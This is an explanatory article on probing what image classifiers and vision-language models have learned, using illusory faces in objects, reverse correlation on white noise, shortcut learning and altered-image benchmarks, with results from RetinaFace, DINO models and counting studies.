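# Using pareidolia, minimal images and caricature to test what a neural network has learned

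## Learned concepts, intended concepts and how a test image can compare them

A neural network that labels images learns its categories from examples, without being given a definition of a face or any other category. A training algorithm adjusts a very large number of internal settings until the network labels the examples correctly, and those settings determine the network's rule for each category. That rule and the human one mostly give the same label to an ordinary photograph, but it is harder to tell whether they are the same rule. One way to find out is to test the network with the kinds of odd pictures that researchers have long used to study human perception, such as a wall socket that looks like a face, a tiny crop of a photograph, a caricature, or plain noise.

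RetinaFace is a network that draws a box around each human face in a photograph. *RetinaFace* (2019) reports an average precision of 91.4% on WIDER FACE, a standard test made of photographs of people. Average precision drops when the network misses faces or gives false alarms. In one very crowded selfie, the network located about 900 of the 1,151 faces. It can also be tested on a picture of an electrical socket whose holes look like two eyes and a mouth. People see a face there even though they know it is a socket. Psychologists call this *pareidolia*, which means perceiving a meaningful pattern, typically a face, where none is depicted.

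In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) ran RetinaFace on about 4,500 such regions, cut from photographs of everyday objects. It detected a face in about 1% of them. They also asked two models that answer in words, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, what kind of face each region showed. For regions that people saw as an animal, a cartoon or something else non-human, both models answered "human" about half the time. Qwen2-VL also answered "human" for every patch of a single flat colour.

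Whether the 1% is a failure depends on the *intended concept*, the category that the people who train or use a network mean by a word such as "face". RetinaFace's developers wanted it to detect human faces, so they may have meant it to ignore a socket that looks like a face. Somebody who asks a child to point out all the faces in the kitchen means a wider category. The *learned concept* is whatever the trained network uses to determine whether the word applies.

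### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes in pixel values and puts out one number for each category it knows. These numbers are *logits*. They can be any size, positive or negative, and the category with the largest one is the answer. To turn them into something that looks like probabilities, most classifiers apply a function called *softmax*. If $f_k$ is the logit for category $k$, then

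$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}.$$

The results are positive and add up to one, and the largest is usually, but misleadingly, called the network's "confidence". Suppose the logits for cat, dog and horse are 5, 2 and 1. Softmax gives cat about 94%. If we subtract 10 from all three, every category scores badly, but cat still gets 94% because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An image that resembles nothing the network knows can therefore be classified as a cat with high "confidence" if its cat logit is a few points higher than the others, even when all of them are low.

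This happens with real networks. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, compare two images under a classifier with 100 categories. The classifier gets the easy image right but ranks the true category of the hard one 27th. The top softmax values are nearly the same, 1.0 for the easy image and 0.998 for the hard one, but a score that keeps the overall size of the logits (essentially the logarithm of the sum in the denominator above) is 32.49 for the easy image and 14.08 for the hard one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

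Confidence does carry some information. In the same experiment, a randomly chosen real digit received higher confidence than a random noise image about 90% of the time. But high confidence on a strange picture is weak evidence of anything. A softmax layer can split its probability between two overlapping categories, as *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) points out, and still fail to lower its confidence far from its training data.

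Four kinds of network appear often in this research. A *convolutional network* slides small filters across the image, so that early units respond to small neighbourhoods and later units combine those responses. A *vision transformer* cuts the image into patches and uses an operation called attention to update each patch's representation with information from all the others. *CLIP* has one encoder for images and another for text, trained to give matching images and captions similar representations. To classify an image with CLIP, a researcher writes a short text for each category and picks the one whose representation is closest to the image's. *Generative vision-language models* answer in words, and *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) describes them as a vision encoder joined to a language model through a small adaptor.

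"The network called it a face" can mean several things. A detector calls an image a face when a score passes a threshold. CLIP does so when "a human face" fits the image better than the other texts offered, even if the fit is poor. A generative model does so when it produces the word in response to an image and a question together, and the question may have strongly influenced the answer.

### Shortcuts

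The *training distribution* is the population of images that the training examples come from. A standard accuracy test draws new images from the same population, so it can miss a network's reliance on a feature other than the intended one. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a simple example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could appear elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by location.

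At least three rules solve the training pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller). Testing on more pictures of the same sort cannot show which rule the network learned, and nothing in the training data indicates that people meant shape. A *feature* is any property of the input that changes the network's answer, and a *shortcut* is a feature that works on the training distribution but is not what people meant. Geirhos and colleagues describe a real case, a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

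A network's design partly determines which shortcuts it learns. A convolutional network would not have learned the location shortcut, because it applies the same filters at every position.

### Four senses of a match

"The network has learned what we meant" can make at least four claims, each stricter than the one before:

1. The network gives the answers people give on ordinary images, meaning images from the training distribution.
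2. It also gives the answers people give on unusual images that the training did not cover.
3. The same features drive the answers. What changes a person's label changes the network's label, and what leaves the one alone leaves the other alone.
4. The computation inside, from the features to the answer, is the same.

A model can give the intended answer for every ordinary image in a test and for almost none of the unusual ones. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), five leading models correctly answered every identification and counting question about pictures of familiar things. When shown mammals with an added fifth leg, they counted the legs correctly only 2.5% of the time. The 2025 models averaged 17% across all the altered pictures, but that figure is out of date, since *SABRE* (2026) reports 60.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same benchmark.

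The gap has narrowed but not closed. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) contains 554 pairs of pictures, and the two pictures in each pair differ only in the number of some part, such as ears or wheels. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People, who saw each picture for a few seconds, scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Most of the model results are with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but switching it on in four of the models added only about four points.

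A classifier can do well on ordinary images by relying on features that nobody would accept. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers that recognised horses with excellent accuracy in a public set of 9,963 photographs. One, a deep network, relied on the horse and rider. The other, an older design that summarises local image patches statistically, relied heavily on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small source tag that had gone unnoticed for years. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the older classifier's "horse" answer but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's label from "car" to "horse".

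The network itself had a flaw in another category, aeroplanes. It recognised them partly by the strip of padding that pre-processing adds to make an image square, because that strip tends to be plain blue sky around aeroplanes. Changing the padding style strongly affected its output. The network matched people on ordinary aeroplane pictures despite using this unrelated feature.

Two networks can agree on every possible input and still differ inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using networks that take in a pixel's coordinates and output its colour, so that one picture shows everything a network does. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search and another was trained conventionally, but both draw the same skull. No test image could tell them apart, because their outputs are identical. Yet their inner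 units look radically different when drawn as pictures. The first network's units show tidy, reusable parts, while the second's show fragments. This difference matters when someone changes the weights, because the first network then produces sensible variations on a skull far more often. However, each of these networks draws only one image, and neither classifies anything.

It is also very hard to check whether a network's internal computation matches a person's, because nobody fully knows what a brain computes when it sees a face. Test images can mostly help show whether the network and people respond alike to unusual images and whether they use the same features.

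### Why "having a concept" settles nothing

Researchers disagree about whether networks learn human concepts, partly because they set different requirements for having a concept. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) distinguishes two functions of a concept. It sorts things into those it applies to and those it does not, and it lets its owner perform tasks. For example, a child has learned addition if she can solve moderately hard sums that she has never seen. Both abilities come in degrees. Freiesleben holds that part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active on instances of the concept and removing or altering it takes away what the concept contributes to the prediction.

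Chris Olah and colleagues are optimistic that networks learn human concepts. In 2020 they described circuits in a vision network that seem to assemble a car out of wheels and windows. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* cites that work, along with evidence of human chess concepts inside the game-playing network AlphaZero, but still calls the question open. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) says it is a misconception in its field that networks learn human concepts by accident. Units may be active when a concept is present without playing its causal role, and a network doesn't need an abstract concept for a simple classification task if a shortcut works. The philosopher Florian Boge takes a middle position. He proposes that networks develop "functional concept proxies", which function like concepts in certain contexts but lack their meaning and their ties to other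 concepts.

Freiesleben thinks the evidence is mixed on whether networks learn human concepts. In his example, a network could tell sweaters from shoes by their overall shape, by pleats and laces, by a knitted texture that people ignore, or by the background of the shop photographs. Parts of a trained network often transfer well to a new task with little new data, which would not happen if they held only the quirks of one dataset. But networks also mislabel *adversarial examples*, which are ordinary images changed slightly to cause the error. In a well-known case, noise too faint to see changes a network's label from "panda" to "gibbon", a mistake that a network with all and only human concepts could not make.

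Freiesleben complains that the literature is vague about what learning a concept means, and so offers anecdotes instead of hypotheses. Because of this vagueness, neither response to the face-like socket can count against the claim that a network has learned the concept of a face. If the network ignores the socket, an admirer can say that it knows what a real face is. If it reports a face, the admirer can say that it has grasped faces in general.

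A claim that can fail has to name a feature, a set of images and an unwelcome outcome. "This classifier's answer depends on the horse" is such a claim: paint over the corner of the picture, and the answer should stand. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) uses similar terms, a "contract" for an explicit statement of how a predictor should behave and a "stress test" for an evaluation on specially designed inputs that could prove it false. A *stimulus probe* is a specially built or chosen input that tests which features drive an answer. (It has nothing to do with a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations.)

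### What weak and exaggerated images add

Almost everything in a clear photograph of a face indicates that it is a face, including the outline, the eyes, the skin texture and the shoulders underneath. A rule based on any one of these cues gives the right label, so a correct label is little evidence of which rule was used. To find out more, perception researchers can degrade an image until few cues remain, choose one that can be seen in two ways, or exaggerate a single property and test whether the response grows with it.

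Bayes' rule gives a convenient way to keep the books, whether or not any brain or network computes it:

$$\frac{P(\text{face}\mid x)}{P(\text{no face}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid \text{face})}{P(x\mid \text{no face})}\times\frac{P(\text{face})}{P(\text{no face})}.$$

The left side is the odds that an observer gives to a face after seeing the image $x$. On the right, the first factor is how much better the image fits the observer's own idea of a face than its idea of everything else, and the second is how much the observer expected a face beforehand. A good photograph of a face makes the first factor very large, so expectation hardly matters. As the image gets weaker, that factor shrinks towards 1. The answer then depends more on the observer, both on what it expected and on any slight resemblance between the image and its *template*, the pattern against which the observer appears to match its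 input.

Individual mistakes on such images are therefore worth studying. When the models in *CounterCount* got an altered picture wrong, 77% of their wrong answers were the usual number for that animal or object. Each question had four options, so if the wrong answers had been spread evenly, only about a third would have been the usual number. These mistakes suggest that the models recognise the subject and recall its standard count. To test this, Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, which made almost no difference, so the name in the question was not causing the mistakes. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which makes the subject harder to recognise, raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Recognising the subject therefore explains some of the bias. It may not explain all of it, because the gain was small, although the unblurred parts often reveal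 the subject by themselves (a leg may be recognisable as a bird's).

A weak image exposes a network's template, but it also lets non-visual factors, such as habits of answering and hints in the question, influence the response. When Chen and colleagues changed only the description of the categories, LLaVA-1.5 went from calling about a tenth of the non-human faces "human" to calling nearly all of them "human". A raw count of faces seen in sockets therefore depends on both the template and the wording. This is why studies of illusory faces need *control images*, which keep properties such as the colours but remove the arrangement that looks like a face.

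## Patterns reported in pure noise

White noise is the extreme case of a weak image. A computer sets each pixel's brightness independently at random, so the picture contains no face, letter or outline. People who expect a face will still report one surprisingly often. Although any single report could be a guess, thousands together can show what the observer was looking for. *Reverse correlation* extracts this as a picture called a *classification image*.

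### How averaging noise brings out a template

The procedure has four steps:

1. Show the observer a noise image and ask whether it contains the target, for example a face.
2. Record the "yes" or "no", and repeat many times with fresh noise.
3. Average all the images that got a "yes", pixel by pixel, and do the same for those that got a "no".
4. Subtract the "no" average from the "yes" average.

If an observer presses keys at random, the "yes" and "no" averages are both the same flat grey, and the difference between them is blank. But if the observer is slightly more likely to answer "yes" when the noise happens to be a bit darker where the eyes would be, those pixels will be darker in the "yes" average than in the "no" average, and the difference will show two dark spots.

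For one kind of observer this recovers the template exactly, given enough trials. A *linear observer* has a weight $w_i$ for each pixel. It multiplies each pixel's brightness $n_i$ by the weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold $c$:

$$\sum_i w_i n_i > c.$$

The weights are its template. Any noise image is the sum of a multiple of the template and a remainder that adds nothing to the total. If the noise is Gaussian (each pixel follows the same bell curve), these two parts are statistically independent. The answer depends only on the first part, so the remainder has the same average in both groups and cancels in the subtraction. This leaves the template multiplied by some positive number.

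The method can mislead when the observer is nonlinear, as both people and deep networks are. If an observer accepts both a face and its photographic negative, every noise image that gets a "yes" has an equally likely counterpart, with light and dark swapped, that also gets a "yes". The average is therefore blank even though the observer has a definite template. If an observer accepts a face anywhere in the picture, the average is a smear of templates from many positions. An observer who needs two dark eyes together can produce much the same picture as one who needs only one of them, so the classification image may not show whether the arrangement matters. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* describes linearity as a strong assumption and notes that the distortion depends on how badly the observer violates it.

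### How many trials it takes

Suppose a linear observer has no bias towards either answer, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. Measured along the template, the "yes" images average about $0.8\sigma$ above zero and the "no" images the same amount below it, which gives a gap of $1.6\sigma$. If the template spreads evenly over $d$ pixels, each pixel's share of the gap is $1.6\sigma/\sqrt{d}$. After $N$ trials, the chance error in each pixel of the difference is $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. The signal-to-noise ratio per pixel is therefore

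$$\text{SNR} \approx 0.8\sqrt{\frac{N}{d}}.$$

With 10,000 trials and a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, this is about 2.5, enough to make out a shape. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for networks, has 150,528 numbers, and the same quality takes about 1.5 million trials, or about 17 days without sleep for a person answering once a second.

Real observers do worse than this. If an observer ignores the image and guesses on half of the trials, the ratio halves, so the experiment needs four times as many trials. If an observer answers "yes" to only 1% of the images, it needs about nine times as many, because the "yes" average includes so few images. This matters for networks because they often give nearly all noise images the same label.

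Adding the noise to a blurred picture of a face reduces the number of trials needed per person from thousands to several hundred, according to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*. But the experimenter has then supplied most of the face, so the result can only show how the observer's template differs from that picture. With a network, researchers can instead change the noise step by step until the network gives the desired answer, but this finds an extreme image rather than an average one.

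### Letters, smiles and faces

Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, told observers what to look for but never showed them an example. In one experiment, observers looked for the letter S in white noise with no base picture. In the other, the outline of a face was visible, and they looked for a smile in the noise. A few observers completed many thousands of trials over several sessions and firmly believed that they had seen the S or the smile. Reverse correlation on their answers produced pictures of both.

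Everyone in those experiments knew which shape to look for. Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Faces in the mist*, studied what people look for when any face will do. They tested 699 students with the same 480 noise images, built from randomly placed dark blobs of three sizes. Each student began with 40 easy trials, half of them with a real face in the noise, and then did 40 harder ones. The researchers then stopped including faces, without telling the students. The students did 40 more practice trials and then the 480 test trials, all on pure noise, with each image on screen for at most 0.6 seconds.

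Students reported a face on 32% of the pure noise images in the first experiment. The instructions told them to answer "face" about half the time, so this figure doesn't show how often people naturally see faces in noise. The rates during practice are more informative. When real faces were also appearing, the students whose data Rieth and colleagues kept reported a face on only 5% or 6% of the noise images. This rose to 29% in the practice block without faces and to 39% in the main trials. The type of noise stayed the same, so the change came from the students, who apparently needed less evidence to answer "face" as the task seemed to get harder. Most of them said afterwards they were convinced some of the main trials had contained faces.

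The classification image from this experiment did not look like a face. Its dark patches were scattered over the picture, with a bias to the left. When a second group looked for letters, the patches clustered in the centre. In a third experiment, Rieth and colleagues drew a roughly head-sized oval on every image and again asked people to look for faces. The dark patches then fell roughly where the eyes, nose and mouth would be.

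Rieth and colleagues think that students in the first experiment responded to face-like patterns wherever they appeared, so the average combined many displaced faces. A nonlinear observer should produce this kind of blur, so the students might have had good face templates even though their classification image was shapeless. The researchers think the oval then fixed the position, which made the faces line up. The data also could not exclude the possibility that each student consistently expected the face in one place, but that the place differed between students.

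Pooling hundreds of students averages out their individual quirks but not those of the noise, since they all saw the same 480 pictures. If these happened to be darker on one side, the pictures could produce a lopsided result. Rieth and colleagues therefore showed some students the images upside down. The left bias for faces stayed on the left, so it came from the observers. The side bias for letters switched sides with the pictures, so it came from the noise.

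### A stored picture or a strategy

Gosselin and Schyns believe their method reveals the representation of the letter S that people hold in memory. In a commentary, *You are about to see pictorial representations!* (2003), they place perceptions of patterns in noise on a continuum between imagery, which the mind generates, and signals from the outside world. They were disputing Zenon Pylyshyn's argument against the idea that the mind superimposes picture-like representations on a scene.

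However, somebody told to find an S may decide to look for a dark curve at the upper left and another at the lower right. Averaging their answers would then produce an S whether or not they have a picture of one in memory. Rieth and colleagues raise this problem, and it was one of their reasons for using a whole class of targets. But their practice faces were all centred and similar in size, which could also have taught students what to look for.

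Laflamme and Enns (2019), in *Superstitious Perception*, asked people to detect a target in white noise, and told them either to search actively or to let the image come to them passively. People were more likely to report the target falsely when the noise slightly resembled it, but only in the passive condition. Active and passive searchers presumably had the same memories, so the results of reverse correlation depend on how people do the task as well as on what they have stored in memory.

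Two other results give some support to the idea of a stored template. A write-up on cogsci.nl describes a 2012 experiment by Smith, Gosselin and Schyns in which reasonably clear outlines of faces emerged from random noise for individual participants, without pooling data across people. In *Individual differences in classification images of Mooney faces*, people viewed two-tone portraits with added noise and judged which of several looked more like a face. Upright portraits gave classification images that looked like faces, and inverted ones gave less recognisable images. A rule such as "look for dark patches here and here" should work equally well upside down. However, that difference rests on casual inspection, and the portraits supplied much of the structure.

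Laflamme and Enns gave the same task to AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and set its threshold so that it reported the target as often as people did. Its answers resembled those of the passive group more than those of the active group. Laflamme (2017) reports in the thesis *Superstitious perception in humans and convolutional neural networks* that the network's classification images were similar to the human ones, but its answers were more consistent. Changing how often the network answered "yes" could not reproduce the difference between active and passive people. So a network can match people on this test when they use one strategy but not when they use another. Rounding the network's weights to four decimal places made the target noticeably less clear in its classification images, though the shape was still visible.

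### Templates from networks

Running many trials is easier with a network than with a person, because a network doesn't get tired. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, fed a million noise images to a small convolutional network that classified handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, then averaged the images that received each label. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as those digits, and 10,000 images were enough for the shapes to start to appear. The network labelled most of the noise images as 8. When Borji and Lin fed the averages back in, the network labelled each one correctly except the 8, which it labelled as a 2.

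Borji and Lin took the digit-like pictures as a hint that convolutional networks extract features the way human vision does, but their own comparison with logistic regression counts against this. Logistic regression is a much simpler classifier that gives each digit one weight per pixel, which makes it close to a linear observer. Its classification images did not look like digits. Yet when Borji and Lin used the images as templates and assigned each test digit to the best match, accuracy was 47.6% with the logistic regression templates and 25.8% with those from the convolutional network, where guessing would give 10%. A template's resemblance to a digit, as people see it, is therefore a poor guide to how much of the classifier's knowledge it captures.

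The most useful result for detecting shortcuts came from a network that Borji and Lin had deliberately corrupted. They put a small x-shaped mark in the top left corner of half the zeros in the training set and relabelled those zeros as ones. The network was almost perfect on clean digits, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem, but it labelled marked zeros as ones. The classification images, which required only the network's final labels, showed a strong response at the position of the mark. The method was helped by tiny pictures and a mark that was always in the same place. A watermark that moved between photographs would have left a smear, like the students' faces.

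When Borji and Lin repeated the experiment on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories, the averages did not resemble the objects. Too few trials is an unlikely reason, because by the formula above, a million images should give a linear observer's template a ratio of nearly 5 even for a category that received only 1% of them. Borji and Lin suggest that the objects are less neatly aligned than digits, which fits the problem of varying position. The averages still classified 23.7% of the photographs correctly when used as templates.

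The method barely worked on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Borji and Lin used a million images of noise with some structure. The best of seven networks assigned no images to 564 categories, and two networks assigned every image to a single category. Classifying with the best network's templates was 0.18% accurate, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The noise images were also much smaller than the images these networks had trained on, so using more and larger ones might have improved the result.

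In *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014), Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues drew random numbers for the features in a late layer of a convolutional network, rather than for the pixels, and used an algorithm to turn each set of features into a picture. The pictures looked like noise with edges and patches of colour. Online workers judged 150,000 of them, marking those in which they saw a given object. When Vondrick and colleagues averaged the features of the images marked as cars, the result showed a blurry vehicle on a dark road under a lighter sky. For "sports ball", the average from workers in India showed a red ball, the colour of a cricket ball, while the average from workers in the United States showed an orange or brown one.

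These templates could find objects in real photographs. Average precision was 23.8% for televisions, compared with 2.6% by chance, but only 6.0% for bottles, compared with 4.5%. The observers were people, so the templates are evidence about human concepts. They also depend on the network's features, which were learned from labelled photographs and determined what kinds of noise the observers could see. Hand-designed features gave competitive results, so the network's training cannot fully explain the templates' performance.

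### Patterns that belong to no concept

*Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reported a different kind of pattern in noise. Lin and colleagues studied DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3, three generations of vision transformers that learn from images without labels. They looked at the internal vector that the last layer computes for each image patch, because these networks have no "face" output and give no yes-or-no answer by which to sort the noise.

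They fed in one white-noise image and found the directions in which the patch vectors varied most. Each direction gives every patch a coefficient $c$, and these coefficients form a map over the image. Because the noise in one patch has nothing to do with the noise in the next, neighbouring coefficients should be unrelated unless the network itself relates them. Lin and colleagues tested this with a statistic called Moran's $I$:

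$$I = \frac{\text{average of } c_a c_b \text{ over neighbouring patches } a, b}{\text{average of } c_a^2 \text{ over all patches}}.$$

$I$ is close to 0 for a map without structure and close to 1 for a smooth one. A direction counted as coherent if its $I$ was clearly above the chance value, which for a grid of 28 by 28 patches means above roughly 0.11. The test took directions in order of decreasing variance and stopped at the first one that failed. In the medium-sized ("Base") version of DINOv3, the first 13 directions passed, and the leading ones formed smooth waves across the image with $I$ between 0.96 and 1.00. In DINOv2-Base, 62 passed. DINO's patterns were faint gradients.

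A second measure, the *pareidolia index*, shows how much of the response is the same for every noise image. Lin and colleagues averaged the responses within each of two sets of four noise images, then calculated how much of the total response the two averages shared. An index of 1 means the network responds identically to all noise, and 0 means the response changes completely from one noise image to the next.

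Lin and colleagues call this pareidolia "of another kind". The word here means only that a network imposes structure on an input that has none, which is very different from ordinary pareidolia. The waves are not a template of a face or any other named concept, and nothing in the experiment corresponds to the network detecting an object. Different noise images have nothing in common, so any pattern that recurs in a given patch can depend only on the patch's position.

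The pattern still matters for ordinary pictures. On photographs, the coherent directions make up 8% of all directions in DINOv2-Base but account for 53% of the variance between patches. In DINOv3-Base, 2% of the directions account for 65%. This interferes with object discovery, in which an algorithm groups patches with similar vectors and draws a box around the group most likely to be an object. If most of the variance has nothing to do with objects, the grouping goes wrong. On pure noise, the algorithm drew the same box on all 50 test images with DINOv3-Base and on 46 of 50 with DINOv2-Base.

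Lin and colleagues then used measurements from a single noise image to scale the coherent directions down to the level of the others. The table shows how often the algorithm found an object in a standard set of photographs before and after this scaling.

| Network (Base size) | Pareidolia index | Objects found, unaltered | Objects found, after scaling down |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.20 | 68.7% | not applied |
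| DINOv2 | 0.75 | 47.7% | 65.4% |
| DINOv3 | 0.96 | 42.5% | 68.1% |

Scaling down the same number of random directions gave no improvement, so the gain depends on choosing the right ones. An earlier method removes the directions that best predict a patch's row and column. It reached only 49.6% and 56.0%, which suggests that the pattern is more than a simple code for position. In the opposite test, Lin and colleagues added DINOv3's pattern to DINO's vectors, and DINO's object discovery fell to DINOv3's level. Shuffling the pattern across patches first did just as much harm, so the damage came from the share of variance the pattern took up, not from its wave-like shape. A simple classifier trained on DINOv3-Base's features labelled ImageNet photographs with 77.2% accuracy both with and without the scaling, so the information about objects was already present before scaling.

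The cause appears to be the training loss. DINO uses an *image-level loss*, which trains the network to give similar overall descriptions of different crops of the same picture. DINOv2 and DINOv3 add a *patch-level loss*, which trains it to predict the features of hidden patches from the visible ones. Across 24 models, the index in the last layer ranged from 0.48 to 0.96 with a patch-level loss and from 0.08 to 0.24 without one. These models differ in other ways too, so Lin and colleagues trained two small networks that differed only in this loss. A gap in the index appeared within 10 passes through the data and lasted for the rest of training. When they continued training an existing model that had used the patch-level loss but removed that loss, its index fell sharply.

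Lin and colleagues explain this by analogy with human perception. A network that has to fill in hidden patches learns strong expectations about what belongs there, and noise exposes them because it contains no evidence against them. The training experiments show that the patch-level loss keeps the pattern strong in the last layer, but they don't establish that learned expectations are the reason. In the early and middle layers, the pattern is about equally strong in both groups, including the networks that never had to predict a hidden patch, so expectations about missing content cannot be its original cause.

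## Illusory faces in photographs of objects

A photograph of a handbag with two buttons above a zip already contains much of the pattern of a face, whereas in white noise the observer has to supply all of it. Because the pattern's location in the photograph is known, a researcher can test whether a network responds to that particular arrangement. Seeing a face in an object strictly counts as face pareidolia only if the object is not a face and does not depict one.

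An observer who answers "face" to the handbag may have detected a face-like arrangement, may have judged what kind of face it is, or may believe that a person is present. People usually detect the arrangement and may think it looks like an owl or a grumpy old man, but they don't believe anybody is there. A network's output often doesn't distinguish between these three responses. RetinaFace learned from pictures in which only human faces were labelled, so a box around the handbag could mean "arranged like a face" or "a person is here". A model that has to choose between "human", "animal" and "cartoon" is classifying the kind of face, on the assumption that a face-like arrangement is present.

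### How people respond

Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, collected 32 photographs of objects with illusory faces. They paired each with a photograph of the same kind of object without a face, such as an ordinary coffee cup for a face-like one, and added 32 human faces. Online raters scored how easily they could see a face in each image, from 0 to 10. The averages were 9.96 for human faces, 6.27 for illusory faces and 0.70 for the matched objects.

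The researchers then recorded magnetic fields from the brains of 22 people looking at the same pictures. In these recordings, illusory faces were easiest to tell from matched objects about 160 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the same time as the first peak for real faces. This suggests that a fast visual process picks out the face, rather than a slower reinterpretation of the object. Within about 250 milliseconds, the response to an illusory face resembled the response to an ordinary object.

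Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, reanalysed these recordings and put the peak of the face-like response at 165 milliseconds and that of the object-like response at 255. Even at 165 milliseconds, illusory faces resembled objects more than they resembled real faces, but they were closer to real faces than the matched objects were. The viewers judged whether each picture was tilted, so the recordings do not show when, or whether, they consciously saw a face.

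People also disagree about which objects have faces. Villani and Maiello (2026), in *The strength of face pareidolia varies across images*, asked seven people to rate 75 pictures with illusory faces and 25 without. The ratings of any two people correlated at 0.70 on average, and some people consistently gave higher ratings than others. Missing a face that most people see easily is therefore better evidence that a network differs from people than missing a face they disagree about.

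### Training a detector to see them

The 75 pictures came from a larger collection called Faces in Things. To build it, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Faces in Things*, searched a huge set of web images for phrases such as "accidental faces", removed pictures with real human or animal faces, and drew a box around each illusory face in the remaining 5,000. The collection includes more than pareidolia in the strict sense, because only 47% of the faces are annotated as accidental rather than designed.

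Hamilton and colleagues tested RetinaFace on these pictures and then trained it further on different kinds of face. Because extra training alone could change the results, they trained one copy on more human faces as a control. The table shows average precision on illusory faces for two versions of the detector, one built on MobileNet, a small network, and the other on ResNet50, a larger one.

| Further training | MobileNet version | ResNet50 version |
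|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces (control) | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

The last two rows show that the detector can learn to find illusory faces, but the training labels in those runs counted them as faces, which changes the intended concept. The animal row is more interesting because that copy improved without seeing any labelled illusory faces. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that human pareidolia may come partly from a need to detect the faces of animals, including predators, which vary far more than human faces.

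"Seeing Faces in Things" reports that training on animal faces closes about half of the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on illusory faces. This is right for the ResNet50 version, but in the MobileNet version training on animal faces gained 6.9 of a possible 24.1 points (29%). Variety alone does not seem to explain the gain, because adding fog, noise or motion blur to the human training pictures helped only slightly, as did a filter that reduces a network's reliance on texture. A detector trained on many species learns a broader category of face, which is more likely to include objects that look like faces.

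These percentages are not comparable with the 1% detection rate that Chen and colleagues found for RetinaFace on the same collection. Average precision includes weak detections as well as confident ones, while Chen and colleagues counted only detections above the detector's threshold. They also used another version of the network. Their detector responded slightly more often to faces marked as easy to spot (1.5%) than to hard ones (0.2%), which weakly resembles the human pattern.

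### Why faces are not everywhere

Every patch of gravel has dark spots, but people see faces in only some patches. Hamilton and colleagues offer two simple models of why, and both predict that illusory faces are most common in pictures of medium complexity.

In their first model, a random picture is a sum of fixed patterns, from broad blobs to fine ripples, each with a random weight. The weight of pattern $i$ has an average of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$. The face template needs that weight to be near a value $a_i$, with a tolerance of $\gamma_i$. If $s_i$ stands for the two spreads combined, so that $s_i^2=\sigma_i^2+\gamma_i^2$, the likelihood of a match on that pattern is

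$$\frac{1}{s_i\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{a_i^2}{2s_i^2}\right),$$

and the likelihood of a whole face is the product over all the patterns. Each factor is largest when $s_i^2=a_i^2$. If the random weights vary much less than this, they rarely get as large as the face requires, and if they vary much more, they usually miss it. The number of patterns matters too. A picture made from a few broad blobs cannot draw a convincing face, while in a picture with a great many patterns, too many weights have to come out right at once.

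The second model works with parts. Suppose a face has four regions, for the left eye, the right eye, the nose and the mouth. To count as a face, each region must contain exactly one part of the correct kind and none of the other three kinds. Parts are scattered at random, with an average of $\lambda$ parts of each kind per region. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes such scattering, the chance of exactly one part of a given kind is $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$ and the chance of none is $e^{-\lambda}$. So the chance that one region is right is

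$$\lambda e^{-\lambda}\times\left(e^{-\lambda}\right)^3=\lambda e^{-4\lambda},$$

and for all four regions it is

$$P(\text{face})=\lambda^4e^{-16\lambda}.$$

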